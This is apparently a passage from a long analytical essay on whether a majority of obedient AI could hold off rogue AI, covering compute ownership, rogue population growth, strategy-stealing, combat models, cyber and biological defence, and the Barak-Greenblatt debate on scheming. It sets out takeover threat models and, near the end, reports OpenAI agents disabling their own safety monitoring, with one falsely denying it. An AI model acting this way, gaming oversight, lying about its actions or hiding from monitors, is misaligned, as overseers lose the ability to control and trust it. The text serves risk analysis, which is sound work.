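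The result depends heavily on how much computing power each AI is assumed to need to run. Karnofsky used a tenth of the central estimate in his source, a report by Ajeya Cotra. Changing only this figure to the central estimate would cut the population to about 30 million. But he also assumed less training than the report's central case, and he noted that using all of its central assumptions would give a larger population than his.

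Karnofsky wanted to show that AI could defeat humanity by numbers alone, without being cleverer than people. But his arithmetic applies equally to AI that is on our side. If the first human-level model is obedient, responsible people gain a workforce of hundreds of millions almost at once, and a rogue system would need comparable hardware to match it. If the model only seems obedient, that workforce is on the other side, since copies of one model are likely to share its flaws. The estimate is therefore little help in predicting who wins, but it does show how much depends on whether the first model is truly obedient.

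Holding back from running many AI systems could also be risky. Cold Takes uses the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" for a world with plenty of computers and hardly any human-level AI running on them. A single rogue system there would have little competition for hardware. A large population of obedient systems would help just by keeping that hardware in use.

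### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Smaller cloud companies, AI developers and Chinese firms own much of the rest, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of the total to unnamed "Other" customers and leaves out chips smuggled into China.

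The owners often rent out their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
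| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips sold by then at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which 16 million were running if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. The five developers therefore used between 38 and 51 per cent of the running total, and Epoch AI thinks their share was probably less than half. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers and models that anyone can download, among other things. Only part of the five developers' share counts towards Barak's condition, because they also use chips for research and training, which took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025.

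At the rates in Epoch AI's digital-workers estimate, 16 million H100-equivalents could run roughly 40 million systems if each needs as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes. So enough hardware to run a very large population of human-level AIs, on either side, may exist well before 2036.

Identifiable companies own most of the chips and can switch them off, which is reassuring for the obedient side. But ownership figures cannot show that a rogue side is small, because chips that a rogue system rents or hijacks from Amazon still count as Amazon's. The estimates are also far too coarse to reveal a rogue side with 16,000 H100-equivalents, which is one thousandth of 16 million. The range for OpenAI alone is more than 900,000 wide.

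The leading developers' share of the world's computing power is likely to grow. In an Epoch AI scenario, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. If their models are obedient, this growth strengthens the obedient majority but also means that it consists of fewer kinds of model.

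### How large a rogue population could grow

Published figures for rogue AI populations come from scenarios and models, since nobody has observed such a population at scale. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, one writer's more chaotic variant of AI 2027, describes about 100,000 rogue instances in November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. In a comment, the author guessed that the total could not exceed a few million because the models would be so large. Most of the instances do not intend harm; 70 per cent just earn money, and 3 per cent have destructive goals.

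If each instance needs one H100-equivalent, a million instances would take up about 6 per cent of the computing power running at the end of 2025, or 2 per cent if the total has tripled since. Large models need several chips each, so the real share could be much higher. A population of that size would still be a small minority, though far from negligible.

Crawley and Tanaka model when a small population of agents would shrink and when it would grow. In their model, agents that work together succeed more often as their number rises, while defenders remove a constant fraction of them. The population dies out below a critical size, because losses exceed gains, and keeps growing above it, even though no individual agent becomes more capable. In one of their examples, a group of 16 shrinks but one of more than about 463 grows. They note that OpenAI has run around 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical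 problem, but its published tests of agent teams on tasks related to cybersecurity used at most 16.

The figure of 463 comes from invented inputs, and Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any current population is near its threshold. They also assume that computing power never runs short and that a bigger population is no easier to find, and both assumptions favour growth. Still, the threshold is plausible, and keeping every rogue group too small to replace its losses is a more precise task for the obedient side than staying ahead. More capable agents lower the threshold, so researchers would have to estimate it again for each new generation of models.

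### From one thousandth to parity

About ten doublings can erase a thousand-to-one lead. Suppose a rogue side has 1/1000 of the world's AI computing power. If its computing power relative to its opponents' doubles ten times, that ratio grows by a factor of 1,024, which brings the two sides about level. This takes five years at one doubling every six months, or ten months at one doubling a month.

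The rogue side has to grow relative to its opponents, and they are growing too. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. A rogue side that also tripled would still have 1/1000 as much as its opponents. To double its relative size every six months in such a year, it would have to grow twelvefold. If the rogue side starts behind by a factor of *R* and multiplies by *g* each year while everyone else multiplies by *h*, it needs ln *R* / ln(*g*/*h*) years to catch up. If it grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI recently has, while everyone else tripled, it would need about 24 years.

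The last doublings are also much harder than the first. With the total fixed at 16 million H100-equivalents, the first doubling takes another 16,000, about as many as a mid-sized data centre might hold. The tenth takes about 2.7 million, more than OpenAI used for everything at the end of 2025. Somebody would notice that many chips changing hands, unless the rogue side were already running inside the companies that own them. Better software is harder to detect. A rogue system that secretly found a way to do twice the work on the same chips would gain a doubling without acquiring any hardware.

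### Copying the rival's strategy

The majority can keep its lead only if it grows as fast as the minority. In 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect this, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control 99 per cent. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could copy whatever the AI does to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should keep about 99 per cent of the total.

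The argument assumes that for any strategy the AI might use, a group of people with similar resources has a matching one. The influence they gain must be flexible, meaning useful for many purposes, because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run. Copying works well for money and hardware. If a rogue system makes a clever investment, an obedient one can make the same investment and pay the proceeds into a different account. Christiano added that a majority can also stop a minority from doing something harmful, so it doesn't have to rely on copying.

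He listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and he considered the first the most important. If people can build capable AI but cannot align it, then only the AI can use the strategy "build a very capable AI". The case for obedient AI assumes that developers have solved the alignment problem, but several of the other failures would remain possible.

- **Fragile people.** A rogue AI could threaten to release a plague, and people have no equivalent threat to make in return.
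- **Persuasion.** An AI that does whatever its user wants has a weak point, because an opponent can work on the user instead.
- **Threats and recklessness.** A side with 1 per cent could threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half. It could also take risks that a side with more to lose would refuse.
- **Coordination.** AI systems with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to act as one than 99 groups of people do.
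- **Spending.** If the AI puts all its resources into future influence and people put in a tenth of theirs, the AI's 1 per cent could grow to nearly 10.

Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true, but is close enough for people to start from it and look for the exceptions. The assumption also starts with people already holding the 99 per cent majority, which they may never have if developers widely deploy systems they have failed to align.

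In discussing the assumption with Christiano, Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes about their own interests, and that an obedient AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one free to pursue a goal over decades. He added that people cannot copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that he meant an AI that people ask to acquire flexible influence and keep them in control of it, not one that waits for narrow orders such as "start a car company". Other AI systems would help people judge its proposals. That answers the objection, but a system with such a broad task is obedient without being very tool-like. People who insist more firmly on bounded tools can copy less of a rogue system's strategy.

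### How much quality makes up for numbers

Military theory offers another way to compare many weaker fighters with a few stronger ones. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out two laws of combat. His linear law applies when fighters meet one at a time, as in a narrow pass. A side's strength is then its number of fighters multiplied by their quality, meaning how fast each one puts opponents out of action. For example, a side outnumbered 1,000 to 1 can match its opponent if each of its fighters is 1,000 times as effective.

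The square law applies when every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Suppose *A* obedient units of quality *a* fight *B* rogue units of quality *b*. The obedient side loses units at a rate of *bB* and the rogue side at a rate of *aA*, so *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the fight. The sides are evenly matched when *aA*² equals *bB*². If the obedient side has 1,000 times as many units, the rogue units need 1,000,000 times the quality to match it.

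The obedient side gets the full factor of a million only if all its units can join the same fight. If nine tenths are busy with other work, its advantage in numbers falls to 100 to 1, and the rogue side needs a quality advantage of 10,000 under the square law, or 100 under the linear law. Defenders spread across a thousand sites may have no advantage in numbers at the one the attacker picks, which matters most for attacks that need to succeed only once.

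Both laws also assume that each side can hurt the other, at a rate that stays the same during the fight. A weapon that the majority has not thought of breaks that assumption. Riflemen on the ground cannot bring down an aircraft that flies beyond their range, so their quality against it is zero, and adding more riflemen doesn't help. A new weapon might also disable all the defenders at once, however few attackers there are, and then losses would not depend on numbers in the way either law requires. Strategy-stealing doesn't help much, because people can copy a weapon only after they learn of it, and its first use may be decisive. More defenders help if they look for such weapons in advance, but their success then depends on whether they can find what the rogue side could find.

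### Signs that the majority is eroding

A rise in the share of chips whose users are unknown would be one warning, though public estimates are too coarse to reveal rogue AI running on a small share of them. Cloud companies could detect it better by regularly checking a random sample of their own machines for workloads that no customer will account for. It would be more worrying if investigators kept finding rogue systems faster than they shut them down. They would need to search equally hard each time, because a better search also finds more, and they should measure the systems' total computing power, not the number of programs. If that total doubles relative to the world's stock of computing power, one of the ten doublings has been used up.

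Ability needs to be measured separately from computing power. If the best system outside responsible control once needed 20 times as much computing power as the best obedient system to do the same work, and now needs only twice as much, the majority has lost most of its margin, even though the shares of hardware haven't changed.

A cooperative majority can also erode from within. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* models the AI labour that goes into building new AI, and divides it into cooperative and uncooperative work. The division is by task, so a system that misbehaves 5 per cent of the time contributes mostly cooperative work and a little uncooperative work. Partly because of the strategy-stealing assumption, the model gives both kinds of work the same ability to reproduce themselves. But cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident. Under EleutherAI's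 central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 per cent, above the paper's somewhat arbitrary high-risk threshold of 10 per cent. Halving the accident rate brings the share to just under 10 per cent.

These figures may be too pessimistic, because EleutherAI counts all misbehaviour as if it spread to later systems, which EleutherAI says is not true today. If only some of it spreads, the share of uncooperative systems stays small. The model is more useful for understanding warning signs. Observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, but uncooperative systems also weaken the monitoring, so for every path that ends well there is one that looks almost the same but ends badly.

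EleutherAI therefore recommends keeping old models and retesting them with newer methods. If the new tests keep finding misbehaviour that the old ones missed, people had overestimated how much of their computing power was running obedient AI. EleutherAI found some evidence of this in the reports Anthropic publishes with its models, where newer tests found more misbehaviour in the same model.

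## Judging whether defenders can stop the attacks that matter

Even a 1,000-to-1 lead in computing power is not enough for defenders if the offence-defence balance favours attackers too strongly. The condition for a large enough majority expressed this balance as *k*, the ratio of the work defence takes to the work attack takes.

The same attack can have very different values of *k*, depending on how defenders fix it. Suppose an attack costs $1,000 and works on any one of 10,000 hospitals. If engineers have to visit each hospital at $500 a visit, defence costs $5 million and *k* is 5,000. If one team writes a fix for $50,000 and every hospital installs it automatically for $1, defence costs $60,000 and *k* is 60. A lead of 1,000 to 1 is enough in the second case but not in the first.

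The balance between offence and defence also differs from one kind of AI attack to another. A defence against hacking does nothing against a new disease, and an attacker who can't hack might switch to spreading one. Defenders don't need to stop every attack, since banks lose money to fraud every day and stay in business. The attacks that matter here are those that could kill much of humanity or permanently take control away from people, because there would be no chance to recover and do better next time.

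### Why good AI might fail to stop bad AI

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that powerful good AI would fail to protect the world from bad AI in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, and the good AI may be short of resources. People may not trust it enough to let it act. It may also have to prevent bad AI from being built, which is a much larger job than fighting it afterwards.

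The lack of trust is a particular problem for obedient AI. If an obedient system finds a weakness in a power grid, it has to persuade the grid's owner to let it make changes, while a rogue system can act without permission. In a discussion of Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, the commenter Max Ra quoted a passage that lists similar advantages for out-of-control AI: it can steal, lie and start wars, and it doesn't have to coordinate people who disagree.

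Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. He saw three other options, all extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, using friendly AI that does not accept correction, or building an enormous defence system after AI has caused a catastrophe. He thought people were unlikely to carry out any of them. The second option would also give up the obedience that made the defending AI safe, because an AI that does not accept correction isn't obedient.

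*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (Barten and Martin, 2025) treats the problem of trust as a legal one. An obedient AI works for people or companies that must obey the law and are liable for what it does. If a rogue AI copies itself to a stranger's server, the defending AI may need the owner's permission to remove it. Without permission, perhaps only an AI working for the police could act, and only if the rogue AI was breaking the law in that jurisdiction. The rogue AI, however, can break into any server and use stolen money to hire people.

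The law also helps defenders, as Barten and Martin acknowledge. A lawful AI may have money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, and a cloud company can switch off a rogue system on its own machines without asking a judge. Legislators could also give defensive AI wider powers, but those powers might themselves threaten people. Legal limits hurt defenders most when a rogue system spreads across many owners and countries faster than officials can answer requests for permission.

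Barten and Martin favour several imperfect layers of defence, each of which catches some of what the others miss. They also argue that if an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, good defence everywhere else won't prevent it. They call this the single domain theorem. Perfectly secure computers, for example, would not save people from a sufficiently deadly engineered disease. An average across domains is therefore misleading, because it can hide a weak defence in a domain where one win is enough for a takeover.

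The theorem is close to true by definition, and the hard part is saying which domains are decisive. A pandemic could be a catastrophe without putting an AI in charge, since the AI would still need people or machines to run power stations and replace broken chips. Barten and Martin say it is unclear how strong an ability in one domain would have to be.

### Whether a defender needs the attacker's abilities

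*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* holds that defence is not a simpler job than attack, one that people could leave to modest tools. It argues that an AI that protects people indefinitely, without itself harming humanity's prospects, needs broadly all the abilities of the AI it defends against. It may need them to a higher or lower degree, and may need others as well.

The reasoning starts from human conflicts, where opposing sides often need similar skills. Hackers and security engineers both have to understand operating systems and networks and look for weaknesses in them, so a reformed hacker can do security work and a security engineer could write malware. Police officers who confront armed terrorists need to be able to shoot, but they also need to track suspects, which the terrorists don't need to do. Even in a war between a large army and a guerrilla force, individual fights are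 often between two groups of soldiers with guns.

The thesis has an important exception, which its author points out. Because an attacker only has to show that one weakness exists, the defender has to make sure that none does. But the defender needn't find weaknesses one by one if a general measure removes a whole category of them. For example, a bank that stops storing card numbers doesn't need to know how a thief would have reached them.

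The author presents the thesis as roughly right but not well worked out. Where it holds, weak AI cannot defend against strong AI, so the side relying on obedient AI has to build systems that could themselves cause the catastrophe. General measures are then valuable for a second reason, because they reduce the number of dangerous abilities that people have to build into their own defenders.

### Small chances, many attempts

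An attacker that can keep trying is likely to succeed eventually, even if each attempt will probably fail. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that defenders stop all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 0.1 per cent chance of success per attempt, the probability that they stop 1,000 attempts is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, they must cut the attacker's chance to about 0.001 per cent per attempt, a hundred times lower. To be as safe against 10,000 attempts, they must cut it to about 0.0001 per cent.

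Barten and Martin give several reasons why a clever AI might gamble on such odds. An AI that expects its developer to shut it down loses little by trying, and an overconfident one may misjudge its chances. Another might want something much smaller than world domination and cause a disaster while pursuing it.

Cheap computing also makes long shots more attractive. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) compares two ways of looking for a breakthrough in code-breaking. A team of half a dozen mathematicians might spend a million dollars on one promising idea. AI can generate and test a thousand algorithms for a few hundred dollars, so it is worth running even if each try has a tiny fraction of the human team's chance of success. This works where checking for success is cheap. The paper discusses research by nations, but a rogue system could make the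 same calculation.

Adding layers of defence reduces *p* quickly. Three layers that each stop 90 per cent of attacks let through 0.1 per cent, and five let through 0.001 per cent, provided the layers fail independently. But if one attack in 1,000 exploits a flaw that all the layers share, perhaps because the same AI model runs them all, adding more such layers won't bring *p* below 0.1 per cent.

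The attempts may not be independent either. If an attacker tries the same trick on 1,000 identical systems, it will probably work on all of them or none, so the chance of at least one breach is about the same as with a single attempt. But if the trick worked, the damage would be far greater.

What each side learns from failed attempts matters more. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. If neither side learns, the defence has a 74 per cent chance of surviving 300 attempts. If each failure teaches the defenders enough to cut the next attempt's chance by 1 per cent of its current value, the chances add up to only 0.1 over an endless series of attempts, and the defence has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving them all. If instead the attacker learns, and its chance grows by 1 per cent of its current value with each failure, the defence has only about a 15 per cent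 chance of surviving 300 attempts.

Defenders can learn only from attempts they notice and survive. Failed break-ins often leave records on a computer network, but a failed attempt to make a weapon in a private laboratory may leave nothing that anyone else sees.

### Computer security

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has tested how well AI can attack company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

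AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Building it took five months, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier network, it had no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

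OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took no more than 15.4 hours and cost no more than $168, and one took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models worked without help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network takeover to take much longer.

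Several conditions made the task easier than attacking a well-defended company, and a few made it harder. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes most of these conditions.

| Condition of the test | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse | Easier than for a customer using the public version |
| Automatic protection ran, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion | Easier |
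| A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended | Easier |
| One built-in security feature was off, and the software lacked the latest updates | Easier |
| The network was small, with no real users or forgotten old machines | Probably harder than many real networks |
| The models worked without human guidance and with fairly simple supporting software | Harder than for a skilled attacker using the same model |

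The lack of defenders is the largest gap, since an alert security team could disconnect an intruder during a 15-hour attack. But real teams don't always notice intruders. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA attacked two critical infrastructure organisations. CISA's testers gained wide control at both, and only one organisation's security staff detected and contained the initial intrusion.

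Twelve successes in twelve attempts is a small sample, but if the true success rate were below 78 per cent, a run that good would happen less than one time in twenty. A response team might lower the rate enormously, but at $168 an attempt, 1,000 attempts cost $168,000. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all of them, defenders would need to cut the success rate per attempt to 0.001 per cent, as calculated above.

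OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical" if it can, among other things, devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI said its results supported that rating for both models. Other tests suggest that some targets remain too difficult. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra had a 39 per cent success rate on "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

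#### What the defenders can do

Formal verification is the most thorough defense against attacks of this kind. Engineers write down a property that a program must have, such as never letting one user read another's files, and prove mathematically that the code has it. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, a system of 30 million lines would take about 70,000 person-years.

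AI could make security proofs much easier to produce, because it improves fastest on work that can be checked. A proof would hold no matter how many times attackers tried, but it would protect only the property that somebody thought to write down, and it assumes that the hardware behaves as expected.

Companies can also let defenders use strong models before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI's Daybreak applies AI to tasks such as code review and intrusion detection. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to find many flaws in its own software, and then suggested that the number of such flaws might be finite and that defenders could eventually find them all.

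Developers have sped up their repairs of software flaws. The journalist Alexander Martin reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws.

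Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and cheap, capable open models had helped lower their costs. This fits the hospital example. A fix protects nobody until people install it, and a small school or clinic may have no one to do that. Early access also gives defenders only a short head start. In 2025, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in AISI's internal cyber tests, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026.

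The rest of defence is hard to automate. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, gave the reasons in a September 2026 blog post, which Martin summarised in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). An attacking AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works, but a defending AI often has no such signal. The defending AI also acts on the live systems it protects, so a bad patch can cause the same outage as an attack. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

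Chismon describes a real disadvantage of obedience, but defenders can avoid some of it by letting AI act alone where a mistake would be small and easy to reverse, and asking a person about the rest. The NCSC's framework for these decisions covers reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The agency is also building Cyber Shield, which is meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon says organisations cannot yet rely on such agents to protect them.

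### Biology

Unlike hacking, a biological attack requires someone to work with living material, which software alone cannot do. The practical skill this takes is hard to learn from a screen. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps with such work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

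This is reassuring about novices and the models of that time, but it is much weaker evidence about the danger at issue here. A trial of 153 people can miss a modest benefit, especially on difficult tasks, and newer models are considerably more capable. A rogue AI might also recruit or deceive trained biologists, or send work to automated laboratories, and the trial tested neither.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks attackers have an advantage over defenders in biology, though he thinks future technology could shift the balance towards defence. A disease copies itself, but defenders have to design, test and manufacture a vaccine, then give it to people one at a time. Biology is therefore a strong candidate for the one domain where defenders might fail even if most AI is obedient.

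Many physical defences work without anyone knowing which disease is coming, so defenders don't have to match the attacker's knowledge. Filters and ultraviolet lamps clean the air of a virus whether or not scientists have ever seen it, and good masks do the same for the air the wearer breathes. A proof that rules out a whole class of software flaws gives defenders the same advantage.

Defences against a pandemic don't have to be perfect. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once defences prevent more than two thirds of those infections. Clean air that halves transmission, combined with masks that halve it again, would prevent three quarters, which is enough. For a disease as contagious as measles, where one case can lead to 12 or more, defences would have to prevent over 90 per cent. So a building code that requires clean air and a stockpile of masks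 can stop some pandemics, but they would have to prevent more infections if an attacker could choose a more contagious disease. Obedient AI can design a better filter in an afternoon, but it can't fit that filter in a million buildings, which takes time that people may not have.

### Attackers that nobody can threaten

Governments deter many attacks they could not block, because attackers fear retaliation. Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory warn that a rogue AI would have different motives and might be impossible to deter. It would have no cities to lose, and copies of it might survive any counterattack. Deterrence also requires knowing who attacked.

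They argue that the current US defence programme cannot preserve security by itself, partly because it moves too slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take ten years. As one remedy, they suggest preparing many different kinds of response so that no single discovery disables them all, but they admit that this could start an arms race. They have no satisfactory answer if small groups become able to build very powerful weapons.

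### Building defences in advance

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the best-known case for deliberately shifting the balance toward defence. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that mainly help defenders, such as secure software, air cleaning, early detection of disease and tools for judging what is true. His reasons were partly political. He argued that where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, people can live safely without handing power to a central protector.

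This helps the case for obedient AI, since a widely installed defence keeps working even if the AI that designed it later turns out to be flawed. Buterin also objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario has the leading AI's abilities grow rapidly while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He reasoned that if AI can invent terrible weapons by some date, the rest of the world should by then have much better protection than it has today.

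That reply is reasonable if many people have strong AI for years before the attack. It works less well if one system improves much faster than the others, or if people have designs for good defences but never pay to build them. Generous and colleagues note that governments have long been reluctant to spend money on threats that may not appear.

If prevention fails, the remaining options are poor. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND examined three of them in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025): electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. He found none of them a dependable solution.

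A pulse or a shutdown would also hurt the defenders. Hospitals, water supplies and most obedient AI depend on the same electricity and networks as the rogue system, so either measure might destroy the obedient majority that was supposed to protect people. Specialised AI, like the defender LeCun imagined, looks less destructive, but to chase an opponent across the world's computers, it would have to spread and act faster than people could approve each step. It would then be a highly autonomous system with dangerous abilities, and people would need to be sure they could recall it.

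### Measuring the balance

AISI could measure *k* directly by adding a defending AI to its test network. The defender would first get as much computing power as the attacker, then 10 times as much, then 100 times. If the attacker's success rate falls steeply, having a majority of obedient AI helps defenders a lot in that kind of contest. If the rate hardly changes, the defenders are limited by something other than computing power. The testers should also record how many failed attempts the defender noticed, since it can learn only from those.

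Outside the laboratory, governments could track how long a typical organisation takes to install an important security fix, and run drills to see how quickly health services detect an unfamiliar disease. It would be a bad sign if attackers kept succeeding through weaknesses that already had fixes, or if victims mostly learned of intrusions from outsiders. A fall in the number of successful attacks would be good news, but less so if only small thefts and scams had become rarer. An attack that ended human control would not show up in the figures until it happened, so defenders have to estimate its chances from exercises and near misses.

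## Checking that obedience holds as systems grow stronger

Numbers and strong defences help people only while most AI systems obey. If a large share of the obedient systems stopped obeying at the same time, computing power that people had counted as their own would be used against them. Barak assumes that developers can train AI of any ability to obey. Greenblatt questioned this in the comments under Barak's essay, and both can now cite incidents from 2026 as evidence.

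### Being able to obey and actually obeying

In the discussion below *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Greenblatt agreed that a superhuman AI could in principle be perfectly obedient, and that defenders could probably cope with rogue AI if most machine intelligence were in good hands. But he disputed Barak's inference that developers who learn to train AI on tasks people cannot supervise can train obedience the same way. He argued that an AI could become superhuman in one field by carrying over what it learned in others, as people often do, or by learning from flawed feedback that it can sometimes cheat but that still teaches the skill. Developers might then have a system that can follow instructions and tell the truth, without having made sure that it does.

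He also doubted Barak's fallback argument that AI will stay weaker if developers fail to solve this problem. People can in principle supervise every task in AI research, so AI could take over most of that research before anyone knows how to train it on harder tasks.

Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to produce AI whose results people judge to be reasonably good on average. He doesn't expect that pressure to deal with the worst case, scheming, in which an AI behaves well while watched in order to pursue hidden aims later. A schemer would pass a company's checks before deployment because it would know it had to. Greenblatt thinks that even a company that had caught an earlier model scheming might release the next one without ruling out the same fault, especially in a race with rivals.

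Barak answered with the history of software security. For years, many companies did only enough security work to keep their products from being obviously broken. Microsoft made security its highest priority only in 2002, after huge scandals, and other large companies eventually changed too. Barak wants AI developers to change sooner, because AI is likely to progress faster than software did. He regards scheming as one form of the partial success that worries him most, though Greenblatt said the problems he had in mind didn't feel like edge cases.

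They also differed over what counts as evidence. When a test tempts a model to misbehave, people can argue about whether the researchers caught the model or entrapped it. Barak therefore preferred an example from ordinary use, in which an OpenAI model became too eager to please its users. But he agreed that developers should get to where even entrapment fails. Cryptographers say that "attacks only get better", and in cybersecurity many attacks that practitioners first dismissed as too academic later worked in realistic settings.

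The comparison with software security gives some reason to hope that companies will learn, but it has two weaknesses. First, a scheming AI would behave differently when tested, unlike a bug in a web browser. Second, Microsoft survived its scandals and could fix the product afterwards, but people might not survive a failure of superhuman AI or be able to fix it.

By the end of the exchange, the two nearly agreed on what developers should do. Greenblatt said his concerns would be met if researchers in the field broadly agreed that they had a robust solution to scheming before anyone deployed AI systems that could do enormous damage by conspiring. Barak liked the standard and agreed that the field was very far from meeting it. He acknowledged that his essay doesn't justify his optimism and said he hoped experiments would.

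### How a reasoning system might interpret an order

Even if developers succeed in making obedience an AI's main goal, the system still has to work out what obeying means. Barak wrote that he wanted AI to follow the instructions it has, not hypothetical ones that people might give later. Another commenter, the AI safety researcher Seth Herd, warned that if a system aims only to carry out its current instructions, the surest way to complete them is to prevent anyone from issuing new ones. Barak thought common sense would rule that out, since nobody who asks for coffee wants the assistant to kill them to prevent an interruption. Herd replied that a system can understand common sense without being guided by it. An interpretation of "obey" that held throughout training might change once the system can reason more deeply than its trainers.

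A much milder misreading has already happened. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that one agent then falsely denied having done so. That agent failed both halves of Barak's standard, since it went beyond the intent of its instructions and gave a false report. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" excess persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Two cases are too few to show how common the problem is.

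Herd had set out his doubts at greater length in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). He pointed out that obedience is only one of roughly four things developers train for. Models also learn to predict text, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, and any of these could override obedience at a critical moment. He was especially worried about training that strongly rewards correct answers, because giving correct answers is not the same as doing what people want. If obedience were the only target, he thought, it might keep the system's goals stable as the system reflected on them.

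One reader objected that even this was too hopeful, because no training target fully determines a system's goals. Herd said he had deliberately set that problem aside. Others asked whether perfect obedience is simpler than good values. For example, if someone trying to quit smoking asks for cigarettes, an assistant has to decide which wish is the real one. Herd answered that an obedient system has more room for mistakes, because it can ask what the person meant and the person can correct it. He still thinks obedience is easier to achieve than good values, though he has become less confident that it is easy.

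### Independent failures and shared flaws

Herd thinks even one failure in a thousand is probably far too many. If a million copies of a model each carry out 100 instructions a day, that rate produces 100,000 failures a day. People could live with most of these failures, as they live with typing errors, if they are small and don't all happen together.

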